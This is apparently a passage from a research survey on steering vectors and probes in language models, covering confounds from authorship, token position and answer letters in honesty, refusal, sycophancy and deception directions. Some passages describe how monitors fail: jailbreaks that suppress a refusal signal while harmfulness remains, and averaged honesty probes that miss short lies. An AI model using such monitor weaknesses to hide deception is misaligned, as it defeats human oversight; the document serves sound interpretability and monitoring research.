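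Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept the author the same and changed the kind of text. They used base models, which haven't had chat training, so they replaced the system prompt with a description of a character called Alex. The models either continued a description of what Alex would do, wrote Alex's lines in a dialogue, or narrated events in Alex's life. The researchers built an "evil" vector from each kind of text and tested each vector on all three. The table shows the average rise in the evil score. Without steering, the score was between 1 and 2 out of 100.

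| Vector built from | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

In this test, a mismatch between the form of the text being steered and the form the vector came from did not consistently harm steering. The highest score in a column lies on the diagonal, where the two forms match, only for description. Scores varied a lot between answers, with standard deviations of 18 to 35 points, so small differences in the table mean little. Probes differed in that a change of format or genre often harmed them more than a change of author did.

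### One editor for both sides

The persona-vector recipe needs a target model that can produce both sides of the contrast. *VSPO* aimed to make Qwen3-4B's explanations more expert or more elementary. When asked to write or rewrite at an expert level, Qwen sometimes produced text that was more elementary than its ordinary answers, so on-policy pairs would have contrasted the wrong things.

They therefore had Qwen solve each problem and kept only the correct solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote each solution twice, once for an expert and once for a beginner. The researchers discarded pairs in which either version was incorrect or the two were too similar in style, until they had 200 pairs. Qwen read both versions after the original question, with no style instruction in its context, and the researchers computed the difference in means.

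Both sides are off-policy, but Claude's general habits appear in both and should largely cancel. The two versions also start from the same solution by Qwen, so they share most of their reasoning. Anything Claude does only when writing for experts, like using a favourite phrase, won't cancel. The prompt for expert rewrites even includes suggested words, such as "observe" and "suffices". The vector may also represent expertise as it appears in Claude's text, and that direction might differ from the one Qwen would use in its own writing.

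Even so, the vector worked on Qwen's own output. The researchers steered Qwen at several strengths in both directions, then used reinforcement learning to train it on the results, rewarding correct answers and movement towards the desired style. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, this raised the expertise score from 26.3 to 64.3 in one direction and lowered it to 12.4 in the other. The training contributed to those scores, so they don't measure the vector's effect alone. However, applying the same vector to Qwen at different stages of training kept moving its answers in the intended direction.

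They also measured how probable various expert-style texts were under the unmodified Qwen. The steered answers were much more probable than rewritten answers or answers written under an expert prompt. A vector from off-policy text can therefore produce text that is close to on-policy, because Qwen still generates each word and the vector only shifts its activations.

Using the same editor for both sides of the contrast doesn't remove other confounds. The same researchers built a vector for resisting a misleading hint in the question. Every positive example reached the correct answer, and every negative one accepted the hint and was wrong, so the examples can't separate independence from correctness.

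Another way to get both sides of a contrast from the same source is to write matched pairs from scratch. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits. The sentences in each pair match in length, topic and syntax. This gives more control than rewriting whole answers, but the sentences aren't answers to a user.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) concludes that the distance between the two sides of such a dataset in activation space is a poor guide to steering success. As the researchers added examples, the average distance shrank, but steering improved and tolerated higher strengths. Another reason for caution is that a difference in authorship can increase the distance. In the earlier worked example, it made the vector more than three times as long.

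### Vectors taken from another version of the model

Some vectors work on a model that neither generated nor processed the examples. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built vectors from OLMo-3-7B at 17 points during pretraining, and extracted a usable "evil" vector after only 0.22% of it. Vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished chat model, although later ones generally had more effect.

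This happened even though the examples were third-person passages about Alex by a barely trained model. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, about the same as between the confounded and clean directions in the worked example. So a vector can be far from the ideal direction and still steer.

The result held less well in a second model, Apertus-8B. "Evil" vectors extracted before the model had been trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version, though vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked.

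Similarly, Herbster and colleagues built an honesty vector from Llama 3.3 70B's own answers, then applied it to a copy of the model that further training had made broadly misaligned. The copy's honesty score on the MASK benchmark rose from 46.2% to 79.4% with one steering method and to 74.6% with another. The original model scored 56.3% without steering. The researchers take this to mean that the extra training hadn't moved the honesty direction.

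In both studies, the model that wrote the examples was an ancestor of the steered model, so the two shared much of their internal structure. The results make it unlikely that a steering vector needs text sampled from the exact model it will steer, but text from an unrelated model or a person could differ more from that model's own.

Herbster and colleagues also attribute much of their improvement over an earlier study to better and more specific training examples, along with a careful choice of layer. They reduced dishonesty on MASK by 60%, while the earlier study managed 15%. But they also used new steering methods, which change only tokens that fall on the dishonest side of a threshold, so the comparison can't show how much the on-policy data contributed.

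### Steering along the gap between sources

Chen, Vyas and colleagues' off-policy gap shows what effect the source term can have when no concept is deliberately mixed in. For a single training problem, the gap δ points from the model's own answer to the reference answer.

The researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate the reference answers. During training, they added either δ or its average over all problems to a middle layer, but they tested the model without the added vector.

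Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 59.1% accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the average gap during training raised this to 62.9%, and adding each problem's own gap gave almost the same result. Replacing the gap with random noise lowered accuracy to 54.8%, so the direction mattered. Each problem's own gap contains information about its reference answer, which could make training easier, but the average can't reveal individual answers.

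The direction also affects the model's predictions before any training. Adding it while the model read reference answers generally made those answers more likely, especially when they came from a teacher model that writes out long chains of reasoning. But like Ackerman and Panickssery's self-recognition vector, the direction doesn't necessarily represent authorship itself.

The comparison between teachers suggests that writing style matters more than the author's identity. The teachers came from the Qwen and Gemma families, and only some of them wrote out long reasoning. Gap vectors from two teachers pointed in similar directions when the teachers shared this habit, even across families, and aligned poorly when they didn't, even within a family. The training benefit also varied with this habit. With a Qwen teacher that reasoned at length, the average gap raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on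 MATH, a set of competition problems, from 21.2% to 31.2%. With a Qwen teacher that didn't, accuracy stayed at about 41.5%.

δ mixes correctness with style and format, because reference answers are usually correct and the model's own answers often aren't. Correctness can conflict with style and format. For programming tasks, the researchers found that the reference direction conflicted with the direction towards code that passes its tests, and the method helped little.

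When they added the gap during generation, as in ordinary steering, it didn't improve accuracy, and it reduced the accuracy of the model that had trained with it. They think the vector supplies the style and format of the reference answers during training, so the weights can learn what makes the answers correct. The change that training made to the model's activations supports this explanation, since it was almost perpendicular to the vector, with a cosine of about −0.05.

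They also argue that confounding isn't a major problem in their setting, because replacing the average gap with its top principal components removed nearly all the benefit. That argument is weak because those components could contain mostly style if style is the largest difference between the two sets of answers.

An honesty vector might contrast the target model's honest answers with lies written by someone else. The comparison between teachers suggests that it may matter more for those lies to match the target model's style than to come from a model in the same family.

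### Does a model's own training data make better examples?

Bodin and colleagues propose a different source of contrast data, the refusals and compliant answers used to fine-tune the target model. They reason that this data shaped the model's behaviour, and they call the resulting difference in means a genesis vector. The model didn't write this text, but it has learned to imitate it.

They tested the idea on Tülu-3-8B, whose training data is public, using 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers from each of seven datasets. As a control, they repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't known to have trained on any of them. Each score is how often a vector could switch the model between refusing and complying at some strength, averaged over the two directions.

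| Dataset | Part of Tülu's training data? | Tülu | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, examples left out of training | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot, examples used in training | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

Bodin and colleagues point out that the training datasets did better on average than the outside datasets, by 0.066 on Tülu. But HH-RLHF, an outside dataset whose answers came from an earlier AI assistant, did better than two of the three training datasets. The average for outside data is low mostly because of Do-Not-Answer, and without that dataset the difference shrinks to 0.012.

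The advantage was larger on Llama, at 0.090, whereas it should have been smaller or absent if these vectors worked because Tülu had trained on the examples. The datasets also ranked nearly the same on both models, with only PKU-SafeRLHF changing places. The closest comparison is between the two halves of CoCoNot, which differ mainly in whether Tülu trained on them, and their scores were almost equal. Some datasets evidently contain better contrasts than others, but these results give little reason to think it matters whether the model trained on the examples.

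They also give almost no information about who should write the responses. Bodin and colleagues read activations at the last token of the prompt, before the response begins, so the vector contrasts requests that received refusals with requests that received answers. The responses only determine which group each request belongs to. Rewriting them all in another author's style would leave the vector unchanged, as long as each refusal remained a refusal.

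### What a direct test would need

A direct test would compare vectors from different authors' answers to the same questions, all computed from one model's activations on the answer tokens. *VSPO* describes three ways to create its expert and elementary pairs that would come close to this. Qwen can write both versions, Claude can rewrite Qwen's solution (the method the paper used), or Claude can rewrite the dataset's reference solution. Steering Qwen with the vectors from all three, scaled to the same length, would show how much the writer matters when the same writer produces both versions in a pair.

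Expertise would be a poor trait for this test, though, because Qwen has trouble writing like an expert. If its own pairs produced a weaker vector, the reason could be a weaker contrast between the examples. A trait that both models can express equally well, such as politeness, would be fairer, provided the judge gave both models' examples similar scores. A second test could take the polite answers from Qwen and the rude ones from Claude. Any loss of steering strength or coherence compared with single-author vectors would then measure the harm from mixing sources.

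## Does it matter where a direction is read and where it is added?

Even if one author writes both sides of a contrast, the vector depends on which tokens' activations the researcher subtracts, and its effect depends on which tokens the researcher adds it to. A poor result can therefore mean that the vector represents the wrong thing, or that the researcher added the right vector to the wrong tokens.

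### What the model has read at each position

An activation reflects only the tokens up to its own position. Suppose a prompt describes a scenario, asks a question about it and lists lettered options. The chat template then adds a few fixed tokens that end the user's turn and open the assistant's.

| Position | What the model has read by then | What a contrast may pick up besides the concept |
|---|---|---|
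| End of the scenario | The facts, but no question or options | Topic and wording |
| End of the user's turn | The whole request | Any instruction in the request |
| Template tokens | The request and the start of the assistant's turn | The instruction, the answer format and the word about to come |
| Answer letter | One chosen option | Which letter it is |
| Body of the response | Part of the answer | Style and wording so far |

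This matters for refusal directions, for example. Researchers often build them from activations at the last token of the prompt, using harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. Harmfulness and refusal occur together in such data, so the difference in mean activations between the two groups could represent either.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal. They read harmfulness at the last token of the user's request and refusal at the last template token after it. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make models interpret harmless requests as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing whether they judged the request harmful.

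Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. A monitor meant to detect harmfulness could therefore fail when a jailbreak succeeds if it reads the refusal signal instead. *HARC* (2026) also treats refusal and harmfulness as separable, and describes a fine-tuning method that couples them at prompt and response positions.

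Choosing an earlier token doesn't guarantee a direction that tracks only harmfulness, and the last token can still carry information about harm. To find out whether a direction tracks harmfulness or refusal, researchers need requests on which the two differ, such as harmless ones that the model refuses.

### Neighbouring template tokens can give very different vectors

Template tokens are the same in every prompt, so any difference in their activations must come from the text before them. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) compared four of these tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model for its thoughts on general statements such as "Life is what you make of it". Half the prompts began with an instruction to act out a concept, for example to personify someone afraid of marriage.

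The table shows the share of concepts that vectors from each token could steer successfully. The 512 concepts fall into five classes. "Topophiles" are people who love a particular place.

| Token | Fears | Topophiles | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the header | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
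| Marker that closes the header | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Token chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

Moving from the opening marker to the closing one, two tokens later, raised success from 72.5% to 99.0% for moods but lowered it from 74.5% to 10.3% for fears. A researcher who tried only the closing marker, as an earlier study had, might conclude that the model has no usable direction for most fears.

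In the last row, Davarmanesh and colleagues choose a token for each layer, picking the one that gives the most attention to the added instruction. Attention is the weight a layer puts on each earlier token when it updates the current one. This raised the average to 78.2%, from 49.3% with the closing marker.

The rule selects tokens that depend heavily on the instruction, so the vectors may partly represent being told to show the trait, like Luikham's vectors from instructed lies. Choosing a good token also doesn't remove the variation across prompt framings that Noël found.

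### Before the behaviour or after it

Another choice is whether to read activations before or after the behaviour appears in the text. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built vectors to make the models mention a given thing, adopt a persona or style, refuse, or answer with nonsense. For instance, a prompt asks a question and requests an emoji-heavy style, and the answer is full of emoji.

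They varied the position from which they extracted the vectors but always added them during generation only. A generation counted as a success if it showed the behaviour and remained readable. The table gives average success rates.

| Text the model read | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

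These are the best scores from a search over layers and strengths, so they overstate what a researcher would get with settings fixed in advance. But when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions, directions read at the last token of the prompt still scored higher than directions averaged over the answer alone.

They conclude that good steering vectors come from states in which the model is about to produce a behaviour, and that having the behaviour in the text is not enough. Comparing the prompt with the answer alone gives weak evidence for this, because only the prompt contains the instruction. A better comparison keeps the prompt and moves the last token from just before the answer to the end of the answer. With this change, success fell from 0.476 to 0.248, although the model had read the same instruction and could also read an example of the behaviour.

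Vectors averaged over the prompt and answer did nearly as well as those read at the last token of the prompt, and slightly better in Qwen (0.527 against 0.506). Ye and colleagues suggest that a style has to continue through an answer, so a token in the middle comes after some of the behaviour and before more of it. To test this, they removed from each averaged vector its component along a direction read just before the behaviour. Success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama. The shared component evidently matters, but about 60% of the success rate remained without it.

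The persona-vector recipe averages activations over the answer's tokens with the prompt still in context. None of the six conditions matches this exactly, since the averages in the middle row also include the prompt's tokens, so the low score for answers alone doesn't show that the recipe is poor.

Ye and colleagues tested behaviour that doesn't continue by using 16 tasks that end after a one-word answer, such as giving the opposite of "big". Vectors read just before the answer worked far better than averages over text that included the answer. This fits their account, although the comparison also changed the method of reading, from a single token to an average.

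To compute language steering vectors, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, subtracted activations on English question-and-answer pairs from activations on the same pairs in another language. They found that averaging over all the tokens was consistently better than using the last one. Language is a property of the whole text, whereas a decision to refuse may be clearest just before the answer, so there is no reason to expect the same position to be best for both.

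Even at a well-chosen token, the activations encode a lot besides the behaviour. Ye and colleagues wrote prompts that ask for a sentence about dogs, give examples, and end with an unfinished answer such as "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They then removed the instruction and examples, leaving only the final question and unfinished answer. At the last token, the activations for the full and shortened prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 in Qwen, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.55 in Llama. Much of a vector taken from that token might therefore reflect the question and the unfinished answer.

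Subtracting the shortened prompt's activation from the full prompt's removes what the two share. This raised the success of difference-in-means steering, compared with an ordinary contrast between positive and negative examples, from 0.601 to 0.863 in Gemma, from 0.584 to 0.725 in Qwen and from 0.348 to 0.546 in Llama. But the subtraction keeps the effect of the instruction, which only the full prompt contains, and any preparation to write the particular word "dog".

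### A vector that follows the answer letter

The model's preparation to write a particular word is useful if the aim is to make it write about dogs, but it is a confound when the word is an arbitrary answer letter. Gao and colleagues built vectors for social norms from pairs of scenarios in NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected. In one pair, someone cooks food on a boat, which is expected if the person is a chef and taboo if they are an engineer.

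The prompt listed three options: A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. The researchers read the activation just before the answer and subtracted the activations for taboo scenarios from those for expected ones. They also built vectors from taboo to normal and from normal to expected. In this data, moving from taboo to expected always means moving from A to C, so the taboo-to-expected vector could represent either change.

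The researchers then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. For example, A might now mean expected, B taboo and C normal. A vector that represents the norm should raise A relative to B, while one that represents the old letters should raise C relative to A.

The table shows how much steering changed the gap in log-likelihood between the target and source answers, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. The figures are averages over four models and all three contrasts. A change of 3 multiplies the odds of the target over the source by about 20.

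| Meaning of A / B / C | What changed | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected | Nothing | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | Two labels swapped | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | Two labels swapped | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | Two labels swapped | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | All three moved | 3.00 | −0.33 |
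| Normal / expected / taboo | All three moved | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original letters, the vector seems to steer the model's judgement strongly. When the letters are reassigned, it still pushes the old letter by 3.00 to 4.13, while its effect on the intended meaning ranges from −0.97 to 2.18.

A simple model roughly estimates how much of the original effect came from the letter and how much from the meaning. Suppose the vector has a part for each, and each part raises its target and lowers its source by the same amount without affecting the third option. When two labels are swapped, neither part affects the other's score on average over the three contrasts. The three swaps then give about 3.6 for the letter part and 0.9 for the meaning part. Their sum, 4.5, is close to the effect of 4.63 with the original letters, where both parts act in the same direction.

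If all three labels move, each part reduces the other's score by half its own size. The model then predicts 3.2 for the old letter and −0.9 for the meaning, compared with observed averages of 3.0 and −0.65. By this estimate, meaning accounts for about a fifth of the original effect.

The letters always appeared in the same order in that test, so "C" might stand for the third row. Gao and colleagues therefore also varied the order of the rows and replaced A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3, for a total of 108 conditions. In every model, the effect followed the identifier more than the row. It carried over from C to Z and 3 but was weaker, so the vector is partly tied to the letters themselves. In Mistral, for example, the effect fell from 4.7 with A/B/C to 1.0 with X/Y/Z and 0.3 with numbers.

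Without steering, the models classified only about half of the scenarios correctly. Their mistakes don't explain the result, because the old letter still had the stronger effect on scenarios they got right under all six assignments.

### How a small part of the vector does most of the work

Gao and colleagues next looked for the part of the vector that changes the choice of letter. For each pair of letters, they calculated the gradient of the difference in the model's output scores:

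g = ∇ₕ[score(C) − score(A)]

This is the direction in which a small change to the activation most increases the preference for C over A. From gradients on many training prompts, they found between 4 and 16 directions per model that captured most of this sensitivity. They then split the steering vector into the part within those directions and the part at right angles to them:

v = v_letter + v_rest

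The letter part had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length, so the whole vector lies about 67 degrees away from the letter directions. Yet the letter part on its own produced 96.3% of the shift towards the old letter, while the rest of the vector produced 1.0%. A low cosine similarity with a suspected confound therefore doesn't rule out that the confound causes most of the vector's effect.

Removing the letter part didn't reveal a strong effect on meaning. The remaining vector moved the intended answer by 0.006 on a probability scale, compared with 0.018 for the full vector. A vector of the same length as the original, made directly from the gradients, shifted the old letter almost twice as much as the original did (0.417 against 0.215). So a vector can score well on a multiple-choice test even if it contains nothing about social norms.

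### Exceptions, and what balancing the letters achieves

Qwen2.5-7B followed meaning more than letters on both NormBank and MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. The other three models followed the letters on MNLI.

On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether an action is bad, ok or good, meaning had the larger effect under all five reassignments, averaged over the four models. This exception may be due to depth rather than the task, because the dataset and the layer changed together in three of the four models. Gao and colleagues used middle layers for Social Chemistry 101, but layers about three quarters of the way through the models for NormBank. When they tried a layer halfway through on NormBank, meaning had the larger effect there too, by 0.061 on the probability scale. At three quarters depth, the old letter had the larger effect, by 0.236.

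Building the vector from balanced letters reduces the problem. The researchers built one vector under each of the six assignments, averaged them and rescaled the result to the original length. The table shows how far the effect on the old identifier exceeded the effect on meaning in the 108 conditions. Negative numbers mean the effect on meaning was larger.

| Model | Original vector | Balanced vector |
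|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |

With the original letters, the balanced vector had a much smaller effect than the original vector, 1.26 against 4.62. When the model answered with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", the balanced vector had the larger effect, 3.91 against 2.85. A researcher who tested only the original letters would choose the worse vector. However, balancing didn't make the models better at telling the chef from the engineer. Adding one vector to every prompt pushes all the answers towards "expected", whether or not that is right for the scenario.

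### When multiple-choice and open-ended results disagree

Gao and colleagues also tested the published vectors of Panickssery and colleagues, which came from answer letters in balanced data. In two Llama 2 models, the hallucination and refusal vectors each raised the relevant multiple-choice score by about 3.3. In open-ended answers, which three AI judges rated from 0 to 10, hallucination rose by 1.60 but refusal fell by 0.13, which could be chance. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but raised sycophancy in open-ended answers by 1.11.

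Letter-following can't explain the result for refusal. When the researchers swapped A and B, the hallucination and refusal vectors kept 94% to 110% of their effect, so the effect depended on the content of the options. Choosing an option that describes a refusal may be a different act from refusing a request. The open-ended tests also used stronger steering, and their averages combine models that responded differently. Hallucination rose by 2.72 in the 13-billion-parameter model but by only 0.29 in the 7-billion one.

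### Wrong content or wrong place?

If a vector fails at a new position, researchers need two kinds of test to find out why. In the first, they change where the vector is read but always add it at the same position. In the second, they keep the same vector and change where they add it. The comparisons of template tokens and of prompts and answers were tests of the first kind, so their results are about what the vectors contain.

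Gao and colleagues read a vector at the end of the scenario, before the question or the options appeared, and added it just before the answer as usual. The shift towards the old letter fell by 98.3%, from 0.218 to 0.004 on the probability scale.

Neither the new vector's length nor adding it at the answer position explains the loss of effect. Rescaling the vector to the original length gave an effect of only 0.009, and adding it back at the end of the scenario, where it was read, gave −0.0002. The remaining explanation is the vector's content. At the end of the scenario, no letter has a meaning yet, so the activations can't contain a preference for one.

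Reading the direction earlier is not enough by itself. The scenario vector also barely changed the intended answer, with an effect on meaning of 0.007, compared with 0.017 for the original vector. The activations at that point may still contain information about norms. The researchers added the vector to one token about three quarters of the way through the layers, so the change could reach the answer only through attention in later layers. Adding it at an earlier layer or to more tokens might have worked better.

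### The same vector in different places

Herbster and colleagues compared the effects of adding the same vector at different token positions. They built vectors for honesty and compassion from averages over responses, then steered models whose system prompts told them to be dishonest or dismissive. They added the vector either to the generated tokens alone or to the prompt as well. Each pair of results below uses the same layer and strength. Both traits and coherence are scored out of 100.

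| Model and trait | Trait without steering | Response tokens only | Prompt and response | Coherence, response only | Coherence, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, honesty | 24 | 38 | 75 | 91 | 89 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, honesty | 31 | 45 | 80 | 91 | 93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, compassion | 25 | 62 | 78 | 93 | 87 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, compassion | 20 | 60 | 71 | 93 | 95 |

Adding the vector to the prompt as well as the response tokens raised Llama's honesty score from 38 to 75. The vector was the same in both conditions, so the difference comes entirely from where it was added. The extraction and application positions also needn't match, since the vector came from response tokens but worked worse when the researchers added it only there.

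Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. The vector may suit this because it was built from answers given under opposed instructions, and the activations on those answers can carry traces of both instructions. But steering the prompt also changes more tokens. Steering only the prompt would help show whether prompt tokens matter more or whether the extra tokens just increase the total amount of steering.

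Kirtane and Huang add a language vector to the English examples in a prompt, the token right after them, the question in the other language, or the whole prompt. They used separate validation data to choose the position, layer and strength for each language. Adding the vector to the examples alone moves them towards the language of the question and leaves the question unchanged.

The results from Herbster and colleagues give little evidence that the prompt tolerates a different steering strength from the response. At equal strength, steering the prompt as well as the response lowered coherence by 2 to 6 points in Llama but raised it by 2 points in Qwen, compared with steering the response alone. The researchers also selected the best strength for each condition from those that kept coherence above 90% of its normal level. Across three steering methods, the best strength was the same for both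 conditions in 11 of 12 comparisons. In six of those 11, it was the highest strength they tried, so a difference could lie beyond the tested range.

Steering strengths from different studies aren't directly comparable either. Gao and colleagues added their vector once, just before a one-letter answer. Adding a vector of the same norm at hundreds of tokens is a much larger intervention, because each new token also depends on the altered activations of earlier tokens.

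### Probes trained on averages but used token by token

Probes have a similar mismatch when researchers train them on activations averaged over a whole answer and then run them on single tokens. For a linear probe, averaging is harmless as long as the final decision is about the whole answer:

w·h̄ + b = average of (w·hₜ + b) over all tokens t

The raw score of the average activation equals the average of the tokens' raw scores, though this no longer holds exactly if each score goes through σ before averaging. The problem arises when the probe has to make a separate decision at every token, because single tokens vary much more than averages do.

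Suppose tokens in honest answers score 1 on average and tokens in dishonest answers score −1, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. If the tokens vary independently, the average over 100 of them has a standard deviation of 0.2. A threshold at 0 then almost never misclassifies an answer by its average score, but it misclassifies about 31% of single tokens. The AUROC is almost 1 for answers and 0.76 for single tokens. Tokens in a real answer aren't independent, so averaging removes less noise and the gap between answers and single tokens should be smaller.

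Herbster and colleagues fitted a classifier to averaged responses, then used its threshold to decide which tokens to steer. One of their methods moves every token below the threshold to a fixed point on the honest side. Another reflects each of these tokens across the threshold, so tokens just below it move only slightly.

Single tokens from the honest and dishonest training responses remained distinguishable. But in Llama, many tokens from ordinary text, such as exam questions, scored near or below the honesty threshold, so the methods steered them as if they were dishonest. Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 82.2% to 65.8% with the fixed target, but only to 78.9% with reflection. Honesty steering with the fixed target didn't cause the same loss of capability in Qwen.

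The damage may come from a lack of neutral training examples rather than from averaging. The classifier learned to separate honest from dishonest reports of a mistake, and a token in a physics question belongs to neither group. A classifier trained on single tokens from the same reports could also put neutral text on the wrong side. To test which explanation is right, researchers could refit the threshold to single tokens from those reports, then refit it again with neutral text included. If the first refit prevents the damage, averaging was the cause, but if only the second does, the cause was the lack of neutral examples.

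Scoring whole answers can miss short lies, because a short lie barely changes the average over a long answer. With the scores above, a 400-token answer containing a 20-token lie has an expected average of 0.9, far on the honest side of the threshold. To catch that lie, a monitor has to score shorter stretches of text, with a threshold set on stretches of similar length.

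## How can a researcher find out what a direction encodes, and correct it?

Suppose a researcher wants to make a chatbot less sycophantic, which here means less likely to give in to a user who is wrong. In each training conversation, a user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it and the user objects. Model A wrote 500 replies that give in, and model B answered the same prompts with 500 replies that stand firm. The researcher runs all the replies through the target model, which is neither A nor B, and averages its activations over each reply. The researcher then subtracts the mean for firm replies from the mean for sycophantic ones.

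In the notation of the worked example, this gives v = c + s, where c is now the effect of sycophancy and s is the effect of A having written the reply instead of B. This dataset can't separate the two effects, so the researcher needs new replies to the same prompts: firm ones from A and sycophantic ones from B. A hundred of each would be enough for a first look.

### List the differences and measure the source alone

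The researcher starts by listing everything that differs between the two sets of replies, with authorship first. Baez and colleagues controlled seven properties in their sycophancy data: the topic, whether the user wrote in the first or third person, whether the user asked a question, the wording of the objection, the number of turns, where the reply ends, and the length. They still expected subtle differences to remain.

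It can be hard to tell whether a property is a confound or part of the concept. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) lists polite tone as a surface confound that its features might follow, but it also counts politeness among seven attributes of sycophancy. Its features track those attributes better than random features do, but they could still be following politeness. A researcher should decide in advance whether politeness is part of the concept. If it isn't, the data should include replies that are polite but firm.

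The next step is to build a direction for the source alone, using only firm replies:

s_firm = mean(A, firm) − mean(B, firm)

A high cosine between s_firm and v counts against v, and in the worked example it would be 0.95. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, introduced a similar confound by drawing about 90% of the examples in a dataset from one topic. The steering vector's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849, and its steering score fell by 46%.

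A low cosine is weaker evidence in v's favour, because answer-letter directions made up a small part of Gao and colleagues' vector but caused nearly all of its effect. The researcher should therefore also steer with s_firm, scaled to the length of v. If s_firm changes sycophancy about as much as v does, either the source explains much of v's effect or A's firm replies are more deferential than B's.

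Repeating the subtraction with sycophantic replies gives a second source direction. If the effects are additive, the two directions should agree apart from noise. If they differ by more than noise, the target represents sycophancy differently in A's text than in B's, and that difference is the interaction term k from the earlier algebra.

### Test within one source, then swap the sources

AUROC compares pairs of examples, so it splits exactly into comparisons between particular sources. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, use this decomposition:

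AUROC = Σ ω_gh · AUROC_gh

Here AUROC_gh is the AUROC for sycophantic replies from source g against firm replies from source h, and ω_gh is the share of all pairs that are of this kind. The original dataset contains only one kind, which pairs A's sycophantic replies with B's firm ones. The new replies add the other three.

Two of those comparisons keep the source fixed. If v scores 0.99 on the original data but close to 0.5 within A and within B, it mostly detects the source. The last comparison swaps the sources, so the sycophantic responses come from B and the non-sycophantic ones from A. A score below 0.5 there means that the source affects v's score more than sycophancy does. In the worked example, the within-source score was 0.59 and the swapped score was 0.04.

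Under that example's assumptions, the scores also give the size of each effect. Converting AUROC back to a separation D gives 3.16 for the original data and −2.53 for the swap. Sycophancy contributes the same amount to both values, while the source's contribution changes sign. Sycophancy's contribution is therefore half the sum of the two values, or 0.32, and the source's is half their difference, or 2.85.

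Mixed datasets need the same tests. If A wrote 90% of the sycophantic replies and 10% of the firm ones, a classifier that used only the author's identity would have an AUROC of 0.90. He and colleagues give the general formula, ½ + |β|/2, where β is the difference between the two shares. A probe that scores higher must be using something besides the author. A lower score is inconclusive, since a probe can lose accuracy between sources while still separating the classes within each one.

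A poor within-source score can also arise because the replies show different kinds of sycophancy. Baez and colleagues built separate vectors for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B but −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. If A's replies give in on facts and B's on opinions, a vector built from one author's replies could fail on the other's even if their styles were identical. The researcher should therefore keep the kind of sycophancy the same in every comparison.

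### Run a text-only classifier and move the extraction position

The researcher then trains a word-count classifier on the same 1,000 replies and runs the same within-source and swapped tests on it. If v does no better than this classifier on any of the tests, the activations have added nothing to the word counts. The classifier's most heavily weighted words may show whether it relies on sycophantic phrases or on A's habitual wording. A second classifier should use only formatting, which identified the machine-written text in three of the collections that Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined.

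Even if a probe is no more accurate than a word-based classifier, the target model may still have an internal representation of sycophancy. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared the two methods in four reasoning models. The probe was about 15 percentage points more accurate in a Llama model but less accurate in Falcon-H1R, perhaps because the signal lay in a part of Falcon that the probe didn't read. Word-based classifiers have less of an advantage when predicting a behaviour before it appears. *The Point of No Return* (2026) predicted when a model's reasoning commits to deception or honesty, and found that word-based classifiers were near chance while activations carried a useful signal.

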